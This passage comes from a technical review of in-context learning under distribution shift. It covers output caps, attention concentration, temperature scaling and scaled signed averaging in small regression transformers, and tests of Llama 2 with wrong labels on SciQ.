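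Rescaling the prompt would correct exactly for the wider inputs. The random networks have no constant terms and use ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, so tripling the input triples the output. Dividing every input and label in the prompt by 3 would therefore produce an ordinary training prompt, and multiplying the prediction by 3 would restore the right scale. The prompt thus contains the information needed to keep the error at 0.23, but the trained model does not use it.

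### The cap on the output

Naim and colleagues propose two causes in the architecture. One is the normalisation step that most transformers apply just before producing an output. It takes the final vector at the query position, subtracts the mean of its $D$ entries and divides by their standard deviation. The result has a length of at most √$D$, however large the original vector was. The step then multiplies the entries by learned numbers $\gamma$ and adds learned numbers $\beta$. If the model reads its prediction from this vector with fixed weights $r$, then

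$$|\hat y| \le \lVert r\rVert\left(\max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt{D}+\lVert\beta\rVert\right)$$

The limit on the right-hand side is the same for every prompt. A line with a nonzero slope eventually exceeds it, so a model of this kind can't be accurate at every query, whatever its size or training.

Normalisation inside the layers does not have this effect. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a large component of the input can reach the end of the network.

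The cap explains why predictions must stay finite as the query moves away, but not which values they approach. In one set of models, predictions for straight lines approached −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones. The training labels range from −2 to 2, so the model can produce much larger outputs, and the predictions had stopped following the line well below any cap.

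Removing the cap on the model's output does not prevent the failure either. A model trained from scratch without final normalisation had an error of 0.0000044 on ordinary prompts and 35.98 when the coefficient range was ten times as wide, compared with 27.06 for the original model at that wider range. Training with the learned scale $\gamma$ fixed at 2, to give the model a larger output range, led to an error of 38.68. Deleting final normalisation from a finished model is a poor test because the rest of the model was trained with it, and the deletion raised the error to 434 even on ordinary prompts.

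If every label in a prompt doubles, a correct prediction doubles too. Naim and colleagues tested this by multiplying all the labels by increasingly large factors. Predictions grew much more slowly than the labels, with or without final normalisation, so even the uncapped model had not learned a correct regression rule.

One could enforce the right proportion by dividing the labels in each prompt by the typical label size in that prompt, then multiplying the prediction by the same amount. This improved accuracy on very steep lines, so scale is part of the problem. But it raised the error on ordinary prompts from 0.000009 to 0.10, which removed most of the accuracy that made the model useful.

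### Attention concentrates on fewer tokens

The other proposed cause is that attention narrows to a small part of the prompt. If the top score among $n$ tokens leads the next-highest by a gap Δ, its token receives a weight of at least $1/(1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta})$, because every other term in the softmax denominator is at most $e^{-\Delta}$ times the top one. The sum of squared weights is at least the square of this weight, which limits the effective context size:

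$$\text{ECS}\;\le\;\left(1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta}\right)^2$$

With 81 tokens, a gap of 5.5 guarantees an effective context size below 1.8.

In the straight-line model, Naim and colleagues kept the context examples between −1 and 1 and drew the query from wider and wider ranges. As the range widened, the gap between the top two scores in the first layer grew and the effective context size shrank. When the query range was nine times as wide as in training, the effective context size averaged about 1.8 tokens across the first layer's heads. In a head with exactly that value, a single token has between 56% and 75% of the weight. Fitting a line takes at least two complete examples, which occupy four tokens in this model, so such a head collects very little of the information it would need.

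A simplified calculation suggests why this happens. In a single attention layer where every token is one number, with no normalisation or positional information, the score between the query $x$ and a context token $t$ is $\alpha x t$, where $\alpha$ depends on the head's learned weights. The query's score with itself is $\alpha x^2$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the context tokens lie between −1 and 1, a query at 9 has a score of 81 with itself and at most 9 with any other token, so the head attends only to the query and gets no information from the examples. If $\alpha$ is −1, the head attends mainly to the smallest number in the context.

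In the same calculation, the layer's output for a distant query is approximately $x$ times a fixed vector, plus a part that depends on the examples but does not grow with $x$. Final normalisation keeps only this output's direction, which for large $x$ depends almost entirely on the learned weights. This would explain why predictions settle at values that have little to do with the examples. However, transformers of this type also normalise each token before each attention layer, so the attention scores in a trained model can't grow without limit as they do in this calculation.

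### Causes and correlations

Naim and colleagues proved that final normalisation caps the model's output, and training a model without it removed the cap but not the error. The cap guarantees failure on queries far enough outside the training range, but it does not explain the sharp rise in error at two or three times that range.

The evidence that attention concentration harms accuracy is correlational. Concentration increases as the query moves away from the examples, and predictions get worse over the same range, but either could occur without the other. The attention measurements also come from query shift, whereas the errors of 0.62 and 27.06 come from steeper lines. The attempts to flatten attention described in the next section did not restore accuracy.

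Models that lack one or both of the suspected components provide a stronger test. These are mean squared errors for straight lines:

| Model | Coefficients within ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| With linear attention instead of softmax | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
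| Set regressor | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The set regressor uses one small network to convert each input-label pair into a vector, averages these vectors, and uses another network to turn the average and the query into a prediction. It has no attention or final normalisation. Every example has equal weight, so the weight cannot concentrate on a few examples, yet the error rises even faster than in the transformer. Neither proposed mechanism is therefore necessary for the failure.

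The only model in the table that handles steeper lines has ridge regression built in. Its transformer turns each input into 17 features without using the labels, and ridge regression then fits the labels to those features. Doubling the labels therefore doubles the model's predictions, so its error grows only with the square of the coefficient range. It is less accurate than the standard transformer on ordinary prompts, and its designers had to know in advance which fitting method the task required.

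The failing models all had to learn from data how their predictions should depend on the labels. Training rewards a good fit over the range of labels in the training data, and many functions fit well there but differ outside it. This suggests that the narrow training data are the main cause of the failure, while final normalisation and softmax affect its details. Broader training helps, which is consistent with this explanation.

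### Training on wider ranges

Naim and colleagues trained three more models on straight lines, using wider ranges of both inputs and coefficients. They tested all of them with inputs between −1 and 1. The last row shows the error of always answering zero, calculated from the formula for a line.

| Training range | Test coefficients within ±1 | ±2 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
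| ±5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| ±100 | 2,218 | 2,374 | 2,472 | 2,093 |
| Always zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 11 | 44 |

Training on coefficients within ±5 reduces the error at ±10 from 27.06 to 1.61, but it does not make the model more tolerant of shift relative to its training range. At twice that range, its normalised error is about 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the original model at twice its own range.

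However, wider training ranges reduce accuracy on small coefficients. The model trained on ±10 has a normalised error of 0.29 at ±1, where the original model was almost exact. The model trained on ±100 has a much higher error in every column than a model that always answers zero, even though all these prompts are within its training range.

The squared-error loss can explain this. With inputs and coefficients up to 100, the mean square of the training labels is about 11 million. An error of 2,218 is 0.02% of that, so reducing it would hardly change the training loss. Prompts with the largest labels similarly dominated training for the single linear layer trained on inputs of varied size. Naim and colleagues therefore do not count the ±100 result as evidence of an architectural limit.

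More training on the original range did not help, because the error levelled off before the end of the usual 500,000 steps. A model trained on constant functions and lines through the origin separately, to teach it the structure of a line, did poorly even on ordinary lines, with an error of 0.11. Its error reached 44.91 at ten times the coefficient range.

### Training on varied inputs

Wider ranges change the size of the numbers in every prompt. Training can also vary the input distribution from one prompt to the next. A single linear layer gains little from this because it applies the same fixed matrix to every prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that larger, nonlinear transformers tolerate input shift better than the linear layer, and that training them on prompts with varied covariances improves this further. With more layers, a model can estimate the spread of the inputs from the prompt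 and adjust its prediction, and training on varied prompts favors doing so.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, report a similar benefit. Their transformers predict a label $\hat y$ together with its likely error $\hat\sigma$, and training minimises

$$\log\hat\sigma+\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}$$

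The second term heavily penalizes a model that expresses high certainty when it is wrong, while the first penalizes one that always expresses high uncertainty. More diverse training prompts made these models more robust under input shift and moderate task shift. Removing token position information helped a great deal on longer prompts.

The second prediction also shows what kind of rule the model has learned. When a prompt contains fewer examples than variables, the examples cannot determine the function, and the best estimate of the remaining uncertainty depends on which functions were common in training. Liu and colleagues found that their models came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor on familiar data but did not necessarily behave like it under task shift. A near-optimal score on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence of how a model makes its predictions, as the results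 from the straight-line models also suggest.

### How varied the training tasks must be

Linear functions can differ from the training functions in direction as well as size. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how much of the space of directions a transformer must see before it can handle the rest. Each function had ten variables and a coefficient vector of length 1, so it corresponds to a point on a sphere. They trained 12 ten-layer models, each only on functions within a certain angle of a fixed direction. The angle ranged from 15 to 180 degrees, which covers the whole sphere.

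Models trained on angles below about 120 degrees were accurate within their training region and less accurate outside it. Above that threshold, models were about equally accurate in all directions, including those absent from training. With noisy labels, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees contains about 94% of all directions, and a cap of 135 degrees contains 99%, so the models needed to train on nearly all directions. Testing on the missing directions is still extrapolation, because they are all close together. With the 120-degree cap, a test function at 175 degrees is at least 55 degrees from any training function.

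The theory of linear attention suggests that a much narrower range of training functions should be enough, because the functions only need to span every direction together, and even a 15-degree cap does that. A full transformer, however, is flexible enough to exploit the narrower range. On short prompts, the specialised models did better than least squares within their own region because they could guess much of the answer before seeing enough examples. The same specialisation biases them towards familiar functions, which makes their predictions worse when the function is new.

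However, models trained on caps of 45 degrees or more did not fully specialise to their training data. They did better on functions from the far side of the sphere than the Bayes-optimal predictor for their cap, which never infers a function outside it.

The number of training functions matters as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 functions, at each of the 12 angles. With too few functions, a model learned only those functions. With more, it could learn new functions from the same region. With many functions from a wide region, it could learn functions from anywhere on the sphere. The earlier model of Garg and colleagues also needed a reasonable number of functions, but with 10,000 different ones it did nearly as well as with 32 million.

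These results concern the direction of the coefficient vectors more than their size. Models trained on caps of 45 degrees or more also handled vectors shorter than those in training, but the straight-line models failed on the opposite shift, to larger coefficients.

### Small models and artificial tasks

Mao and colleagues object that most work of this type uses tiny models and artificial tasks. The objection is fair for this evidence too. The main models here, with 10 or 12 layers, are larger than is usual in such studies but still far smaller than any language model in general use.

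Garg and colleagues compared models of 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters. Larger models usually had much lower errors when the inputs had unequal variances or the query lay in a different region from the examples, even if they were only slightly better on ordinary prompts. But there was no clear trend with size when the inputs were rescaled, and the results for that shift varied considerably between training runs, even with only ten variables. Size therefore helps with some shifts, but results from three small models can't show whether it would eventually help with all of them.

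That variation is also a reason to treat the straight-line numbers as approximate. Naim and colleagues averaged over five random draws of test data, not five separately trained models, so another training run might give an error somewhat different from 27.06. The overall pattern is more reliable because it recurs in models trained separately for six polynomial degrees and with several architectures.

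Naim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out much of the complexity of language tasks, but argue that scale alone can't remove the output cap. This is true of a model that outputs a number directly. A language model writes a number digit by digit, so a limit on its internal scores doesn't limit how large a number it can write, and the cap may matter very little.

The artificial tasks can't show how often real prompts depart from the training data or how large the resulting errors are, but they can test whether a transformer has learned a general method such as least squares. The straight-line models fail this test, even though two points are enough to determine a line. A larger model might pass, but accuracy on data like its training data would not be enough to show that.

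## What changing the temperature does in small transformers

Two groups have changed the attention temperature of a trained regression transformer without changing its weights. Demir and Doğan found that this lowered the error when they made the inputs larger, but Naim and colleagues found no improvement when they made the coefficients larger.

### Larger inputs

Demir and Doğan took the 12-layer linear regression model that Garg and colleagues had trained and tripled the variance of all the inputs, including the query. At τ = 1, the error no longer fell steadily as the prompt grew, and sometimes rose. When they set τ to what they call the optimal temperature, using the same value in every layer, the error was lower and more regular.

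The evidence is limited. Demir and Doğan report the result only in an appendix figure, and they say only that changing the temperature reduces the problem, not that it brings the error close to the Bayes-optimal level as in their one-layer simulations. They also don't explain how they chose τ. Their formula for the optimal temperature describes a single layer with approximate softmax, so it does not apply directly to this model. If they tried a range of values on the test prompts and kept the best, some improvement was almost certain, because the range would have included values close to 1. A fair estimate of the gain would require choosing τ on one set of prompts and measuring the error on another.

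The theory's explanation, that the temperature scales down predictions that are too large by a constant factor, is also doubtful here because the 12-layer model largely avoids that error. When Garg and colleagues doubled all the inputs, the model's normalised error after 40 examples was only about 0.01. One likely reason is that the transformer normalises each token before every attention layer, which removes much of the change in scale before the attention scores are computed. The experiment therefore supports adjusting the temperature under input shift, but it does not confirm the theory's explanation.

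If the labels are exact, there is also a simpler remedy for this particular shift. As with the random networks, one can divide every input and label in the prompt by √3, then multiply the prediction by √3. The factor is easy to estimate, since a prompt with 40 examples of 20 variables contains 800 input values. Demir and Doğan did not compare the temperature with this rescaling. Rescaling is exact only because all the variances change by the same factor, but that is also the case their temperature handles best.

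### Larger coefficients

Naim and colleagues applied temperatures of 2, 5, 20 and one million to their trained models for polynomials of degree 1 to 6. The inputs stayed within their training range, but the coefficients came from wider ranges. These are the mean squared errors for straight lines, ± the standard deviation over five draws of test data.

| Coefficients within | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 5 | τ = 20 | τ = 1,000,000 |
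|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 ± 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| ±2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 1.19 |
| ±3 | 0.62 ± 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 2.10 | 2.93 |
| ±5 | 4.29 ± 0.2 | 4.20 | 4.90 | 7.33 | 8.93 |
| ±7 | 10.36 ± 0.8 | 11.85 | 13.09 | 16.77 | 19.15 |
| ±9 | 24.48 ± 2.1 | 21.58 | 23.29 | 28.05 | 30.97 |
| ±10 | 27.06 ± 2.3 | 29.99 | 31.97 | 37.32 | 40.75 |

Doubling the temperature raises the error about 22-fold on ordinary prompts, but on much steeper lines its effect is hard to distinguish from chance. At ten times the training range, τ = 2 raises the error by 2.9, while at nine times the range it lowers the error by 2.9. Both differences are only slightly larger than the standard deviations, and a real effect would be unlikely to change sign between neighbouring ranges. For the other five degrees, the changes at ten times the range lie between −0.3 and +2.6, all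 within one standard deviation. A temperature of 2 therefore does not repair the failure, but there is little evidence that it makes the failure worse.

Stronger flattening has a much clearer effect. Each further increase in temperature, from 2 to 5, then to 20 and then to one million, raises the error at every coefficient range and for all six polynomial degrees.

At τ = 1,000,000, all the weights in a head are practically equal, so every head computes an average. The model's error on ordinary lines is then 0.27, which is better than the 0.44 from always answering zero but worse than the roughly 0.11 from answering with the average label of a long prompt. That average does well because it is close to the line's intercept. The model's later layers, however, receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

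Some heads probably need sharp attention regardless of the distribution shift. This model reads inputs and labels as separate tokens, so it has to match each label to its input, most simply by attending to the neighbouring token. Flattening the attention of a head that does this would mix up the pairs. Using a single temperature for the whole model could therefore do harm overall, even if some other heads would benefit from flatter attention.

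### Building the change into training

A model cannot adapt to a temperature that is changed after training, so Naim and colleagues also trained straight-line models from scratch with a temperature in the softmax, and others with different attention functions. Sparsemax gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero, and 1.5-entmax is a compromise between softmax and sparsemax. CosFormer replaces the exponential with a linear rule modulated by a cosine.

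| Attention in training and testing | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±7 | ±9 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 24.48 | 27.06 |
| Softmax with temperature | 0.000007 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 4.81 | 12.89 | 22.91 | 30.41 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 11.46 | 23.13 | 29.71 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.000004 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 4.29 | 11.66 | 21.22 | 28.06 |
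| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 4.57 | 13.43 | 24.76 | 32.93 |
| CosFormer | 0.000007 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 5.56 | 16.14 | 28.53 | 37.50 |

None of these changes prevents the failure. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because all five alternatives do worse than standard softmax at seven and ten times the training range, but three of them do better at nine times. Applying τ = 2 to the already trained model gives the same up-and-down pattern. The standard model seems to have been tested on a different draw of functions, although Naim and colleagues say they used the same functions for every model.

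The model trained with a temperature is weaker evidence than it seems, because training can cancel the temperature's effect. If softmax divides every score by 5, training can make the query vectors five times as long, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. A fixed temperature therefore changes the starting point and course of training, but not what the model can compute. Naim and colleagues report neither the temperature they used nor the retrained model's effective context size, so its attention may be no flatter than the standard model's.

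Sparsemax and entmax do not test flatter attention either, because they tend to remove tokens from the average. Linear attention is more informative because a high score for one token does not reduce the weights of the others, but the error still rises just as steeply.

### A replacement for softmax

An attention function from the same group did help. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, replaced the exponential in softmax with a power:

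$$a_j = \frac{s(z_j)}{\sum_r s(z_r)}, \qquad s(z) = (1+b\,|z|)^{\operatorname{sgn}(z)\,n}$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}(z)$ is 1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones, and the model learns $b$ and $n$ in training. This function is called scaled signed averaging. Because a power grows more slowly than an exponential, a token with a very high score leaves more weight for the other tokens than it would under softmax.

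With scores of 3, 1 and 0 again, $b$ = 1 and $n$ = 2, the three terms are 16, 4 and 1, which give weights of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the weights to 0.89, 0.11 and 0.001. Under softmax at τ = 1, the same scaling would reduce the second token's weight from 0.11 to about 0.000000002.

Naim, Bhar and colleagues prove that this difference is general. Suppose all scores are positive and one is the highest. As all the scores are multiplied by an ever larger factor, softmax at any fixed temperature moves all the weight to the top token, while the weights from scaled signed averaging approach fixed shares proportional to the $n$th powers of the original scores. Changing the temperature can prevent this in softmax. If the scores become ten times as large, raising τ from 1 to 10 restores the original weights exactly. The proof therefore counts against using one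 temperature for all prompts, but Demir and Doğan propose changing the temperature with the shift.

In one of the two tasks, a transformer was trained to detect whether every number in a sequence was positive, using numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. When a sequence contained the number 70, nearly all the attention went to that number, and the model classified the whole sequence as positive even when some numbers were not. In the other task, a transformer had to infer a line. A single input of 100 spoiled the predictions for the ordinary inputs after it. On the line y = x, the model predicted y = 2.15 at x = 0.78.

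Naim, Bhar and colleagues found no consistent improvement in these cases from softmax with temperatures of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, or with a temperature learned in training. Flatter attention ought to have helped, since one extreme value visibly crowds out the rest. If the fixed temperatures were also used during training, the model could have cancelled them as described above. Linear attention, sparsemax, entmax and CosFormer did not consistently help either.

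Scaled signed averaging lowered the error on both tasks, and on lines with larger coefficients it did better than softmax and all the alternatives. But it falls well short of making in-context learning independent of the training distribution. The model still did poorly when inputs and coefficients both moved far from their training distributions. It also kept the GPT-2 design, in which a final normalisation step caps the output whatever the attention function.

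The same researchers trained two language models of 114 million parameters. The one with the new function had a perplexity of 19.7 on web text, compared with 21.9 for the softmax model, and answered 54% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 29%. That gap in accuracy is surprisingly large for such a modest difference in perplexity, and 29% is close to what guessing among four answers would give, so the softmax model may have been an unusually weak baseline.

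### Why the two temperature results are compatible

The optimal-temperature formula predicts that flattening attention would not help on steeper lines, because without label noise the best temperature does not depend on the size of the coefficients. With noisy labels, larger coefficients would slightly lower the best temperature.

However, this agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because the layer it describes would not fail on steeper lines in the first place. The formula gives the right temperature, but the theory does not explain why the transformer fails.

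More generally, softmax weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so changing the temperature can restore the original weights only if the shift has multiplied every gap by the same factor. Whether a shift does this depends on which numbers in the prompt change.

In the simplified attention layer that Naim and colleagues analysed, the score between the query $x$ and another number $t$ in the prompt is $xt$ when $\alpha = 1$.

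Tripling all the inputs of a line through the origin makes every attention score nine times as large, so a temperature of 9 restores the original attention weights. Demir and Doğan tested the same kind of shift with several variables and a smaller factor.

If the coefficients become ten times as large and the inputs stay the same, the scores of the input tokens for a query at 1 still lie between −1 and 1, but those of the label tokens can reach 20 instead of 2. A temperature of 10 returns the label scores to their old range but also divides the input scores by 10, so no single temperature restores both. Demir and Doğan's layer does not have this problem because its scores depend only on the inputs.

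Query shift is also hard to correct with temperature because the query attends to itself. If the query moves from 1 to 9 while the context tokens stay between −1 and 1, their scores grow ninefold, but the query's score with itself grows from 1 to 81. At τ = 9, the context scores return to their original range, but the query's score with itself is still 9, which gives it at least 97% of the weight against 80 other tokens. At τ = 81, the query's score with itself is back to 1, but the context scores are so close together that the head gives the examples nearly equal weight.

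These numbers do not apply to a real transformer, which normalises its tokens and has many layers. But they are a reason to expect that changing the temperature helps more when the whole prompt changes scale than when only part of it does, and both experiments are consistent with this.

### What neither group tested

Apart from τ = 1, Naim and colleagues tried only temperatures of 2 and above, so they did not test sharper attention in the trained models. The analysis by Collins and colleagues predicts that a head that averages nearby labels needs a temperature below 1 for steeper functions. If the models work that way, Naim and colleagues changed the temperature in the wrong direction for those functions. They also tested nothing between 1 and 2, so they could have missed a small gain there.

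Neither group gave different temperatures to different layers or heads. This matters if some heads pair labels with inputs and others average over examples.

The most important gap is that Naim and colleagues did not test flattening attention under query shift, where they saw attention concentrate. They tested it only under a shift to larger coefficients, in both finished and retrained models, and did not report how concentrated attention was under that shift. Their conclusion that flattening does not restore distribution-independent in-context learning still holds, because a method would have to work under every shift to do so.

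### An experiment that would decide

The two accounts differ on what a temperature does. In Demir and Doğan's theory, it corrects the size of the model's predictions. If attention concentration is the problem, a temperature should help by bringing more examples into the calculation. To distinguish between the accounts, one could apply three shifts in turn to a single trained model: larger inputs throughout the prompt, a distant query, and larger coefficients. For each shift, one would try temperatures from about 0.25 to 10, choose the best on one set of prompts, and measure its error on another.

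The essential control is to leave attention unchanged and multiply the model's predictions by a single number, chosen in the same way as the temperature. With approximate softmax, this has exactly the same effect as changing the temperature. If the multiplier lowers the error as much as the temperature does, the problem was the scale of the predictions. If the temperature does clearly better, it must be changing which examples the model uses or how it combines them.

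A second step would be to test concentration directly by giving each head its own temperature under query shift, chosen to return its effective context size to the value it has on ordinary prompts. If the error then falls sharply, concentration was causing at least part of it. If the error stays high, concentration is more likely to be a side effect, although the restored weights could still fall on the wrong examples. The set regressor fails even though it has no attention, which suggests that much of the error would remain under larger coefficients.

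Demir and Doğan report that their experiments on the regression model took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, and Naim and colleagues needed about four hours to train each of their models. Repeating the whole comparison on several training runs would therefore be practical, but neither group did so.

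## Language models with shifted or wrong examples

A language model can answer many questions without examples, so it can use what it learned in training when the examples in its prompt are misleading. The small regression transformers could not do this, because every prompt used a new function. The effect of bad examples on a language model therefore also depends on how much weight it gives them relative to what it learned in training.

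### How models respond to misleading prompts

*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and then tested it on kinds of function absent from training. The model behaved as if it were fitting a function from its training class to the examples by gradient descent. When training covered several kinds of function, it tended to use the kind with the lowest error on the new prompt. A model trained on lines and parabolas, for example, would treat points on an exponential curve as whichever of the two fits better. If language models work the same way, they treat examples from an unfamiliar domain as the closest familiar task, and the quality of their answers depends on how well that task matches the new one.

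More recent work tests pretrained language models on prompts that contain errors. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model 16 solved questions from the knowledge test MMLU, with wrong labels on two or four of them. In a second test, four questions appeared twice, once with the right label and once with a wrong one. A third added unrelated paragraphs to the end of the prompt for HotpotQA, a question-answering task. Ordinary in-context learning lost more accuracy in these tests than the paper's own method, which converts the context into small sets of extra weights and adds them together. Since both methods received the same faulty material, the result suggests that some of the damage comes from how the model combines its examples.

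Models that reason step by step before answering have similar trouble. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that irrelevant material in the context easily misleads them. It compares four remedies: better prompts, better selection of the context, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the last two, it introduces a training dataset of questions with and without hints and distractors. The distractors range from random documents and chats to passages that look relevant but do not help. None of the four changes the attention temperature.

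These experiments add errors or irrelevant text to a prompt. None of them pairs solved examples from one domain with a query from another, which would be the closest counterpart to query shift in regression. There is little direct evidence on that case.

### The Llama 2 test

Only one published experiment appears to have changed a language model's attention temperature when the examples were misleading. Demir and Doğan tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each example in the context had a supporting passage, a question and an answer. A retrieval method chose examples that resembled the test question.

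The wrong labels are plausible, such as "tissues" instead of "cells" for the smallest unit of an organ. In that example, "tissues" also appears in the supporting passage, and the test question asks for the smallest units of all living organisms. Demir and Doğan took this method of making wrong labels from a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues on noisy examples in text generation.

In one experiment, 60% of the examples had wrong labels and the number of examples varied. In the other, every prompt had six examples and the share of wrong labels varied. Demir and Doğan used the same τ in all layers and averaged the results over 12 runs. They scored answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same as the reference.

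At 60% noise, adding examples did not steadily raise or lower the score. Demir and Doğan attribute this to a trade-off between added context and accumulated noise. With six examples, the best temperature rose with the share of wrong labels, which is the direction their theory predicts. They conclude that adjusting the temperature makes the model more robust.

The size of the benefit is less clear. Demir and Doğan plot the scores but do not list them or state the gain in percentage points. They also mark the temperature from the moment-ratio rule on the graphs, but do not state how far it is from the best temperature or how much lower its accuracy is. The error bars show one standard deviation across runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a 12-run average is about 0.29 times as large, so the average scores at two temperatures can differ reliably even where their error bars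 overlap.

Whether wrong labels amount to distribution shift is also debatable. Demir and Doğan argue that they do, because false answers contradict patterns in the training text and should therefore give the prompt a high perplexity. But rare words and awkward formatting also raise perplexity, and the questions and passages in these prompts are unchanged. The experiment tests only label noise, on one model and one dataset, so it does not show whether changing the temperature helps with new inputs, where the theoretical case for doing so is strongest.

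### Why a wrong label differs from random noise

Demir and Doğan's formula assumes errors that average to zero and are independent of the correct label. A wrong label is different because it also removes the information the correct one contained. The following calculation uses the paper's one-layer model with unshifted inputs, but it is not from the paper.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the labels have the usual spread but no relation to their inputs, and let $c = 1-p$ be the fraction of correct labels. The average of label times input is then $c$ times its normal value. With $d$ input variables and $l$ examples, and in units of the label variance, the predictions at τ = 1 have a mean square of $c^2+d/l$, and their average product with the correct labels is $c$. The best temperature is the ratio of these two quantities:

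$$\tau^* \approx c+\frac{d}{l\,c}$$

| Wrong labels | Best τ, one example per variable | Best τ, ten examples per variable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 2.08 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 2.90 | 0.65 |

In short prompts, wrong labels make the predictions erratic, and a higher temperature helps by making the predictions smaller. In long prompts, the erratic part averages out but the predictions are too small, so a lower temperature is better. When 60% of the labels are wrong, a lower temperature becomes better at 2.5 examples per variable.

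The Llama 2 result with six examples fits the short-prompt case, although a science question has no definite number of variables. The calculation also suggests that with many more examples, the best temperature could fall as noise increases. Demir and Doğan varied the number of examples only at 60% noise, so they had no clean prompts of the same lengths to compare with.

Errors can also be consistent, as when wrong labels have the right size but the opposite sign. In that case, $c$ becomes $1-2p$. With 60% of the labels reversed, $c$ is −0.2, so the predictions tend to have the wrong sign. No temperature then does better than always predicting zero, which ignores the examples.

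### Averaging out the errors or ignoring the examples

Flatter attention could help Llama 2 by spreading weight over more examples, so that no single wrong label determines the answer. It could also help by making the model rely less on the examples overall.

The retrieval step makes it plausible that averaging over the examples helps. A head that concentrates on the example most like the test question may copy "tissues", while a head with flatter attention also uses the other examples. However, the SciQ examples have different correct answers, so averaging answers such as "cells" and "nervous" does not give a better estimate. The examples share a format and the task of finding the answer in the passage. At 60% noise, most of them instead demonstrate choosing a related but wrong word, and they remain the majority when every example has equal weight.

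In the theory's one-layer model, temperature only rescales what the examples contribute. This affects squared error, but an exact-match score depends on which answer ranks highest, and multiplying every answer's score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Rescaling can change the answer only if something else also affects the ranking, such as the test passage or knowledge from training. If this is how temperature helps Llama 2, it must be reducing the examples' influence relative to those other sources.

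But flatter attention can also shift weight towards the examples. Suppose a token attends to six tokens in the examples, each with a score of 1, and one token in the test passage with a score of 3. The examples together receive 45% of the weight at τ = 1 and 69% at τ = 2, and their share approaches six sevenths, or 86%, as τ grows. Flattening reduces the examples' total weight only if their share of the weight was larger than their share of the tokens, and in a six-example prompt they make up most of the tokens.

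Two controls would help narrow down the explanation. The first is to ask the same questions without examples. If raising τ moves the answers towards the ones the model gives without examples, the model is relying on the examples less. If raising τ mainly corrects answers to questions that the model gets wrong without examples, averaging is the better explanation. The second control is to raise τ in prompts without wrong labels. An equal gain there would mean that the original temperature was not the best for SciQ, with or without wrong labels.

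A more direct test would intervene on the attention weights at the tokens of the test question. The weight on each example token can be written as

$$a_j = m\,b_j$$

where $m$ is the total weight on all the examples and $b_j$ is token $j$'s share of that total. Flattening only the shares while keeping $m$ fixed would test averaging. Lowering $m$ while keeping the shares fixed, with the freed weight going to the rest of the prompt, would test reduced reliance. If only one of these changes reproduces the gain, it is the likely cause. Neither requires retraining the model.

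### The rule's constant and the number of heads

The moment-ratio rule avoids having to try many values of τ, but it is poorly suited to this kind of shift. In the regression model, attention scores depend only on the inputs, so wrong labels do not change the ratio. Noise enters the exact formula only through the correction for short prompts, which the rule leaves out. In Llama 2, the labels are tokens with their own scores, so noise can change the ratio, but the theory gives no reason to expect a change of the right size.

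The rule also gives τ only up to a constant, which the user has to supply. One option is to set τ = 1 for clean prompts. If the ratio were 40 on clean prompts and 50 on noisy ones, the rule would then give τ = 1.25 for the noisy prompts. This requires a set of clean prompts and assumes that the original temperature is best for them. Another option is to choose the constant that gives the highest score on noisy prompts. A free constant can match any one value, so agreement with the best temperature at a single noise level would then be no evidence for the rule. To support the rule, the same constant would have to work at several noise levels. Demir and Doğan do not report which constant they used.

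The ratio has more than one definition. The derivation uses the mean square of the scores between different tokens, while one version of the paper uses their variance when it describes the experiment. The two are equal if the average score is zero, as in the regression model. But if the average is 2 and the variance is 1, the mean square is 5.

Llama 2 has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head has its own scores and therefore its own ratio. Using one τ throughout combines about a thousand ratios into a single number and treats heads with different functions alike. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two kinds of head in 12 language models. Induction heads find and copy relevant tokens, while function vector heads encode the task that the examples demonstrate. By removing heads, Yin and Steinhardt found that learning from a few examples depends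 mainly on function vector heads.

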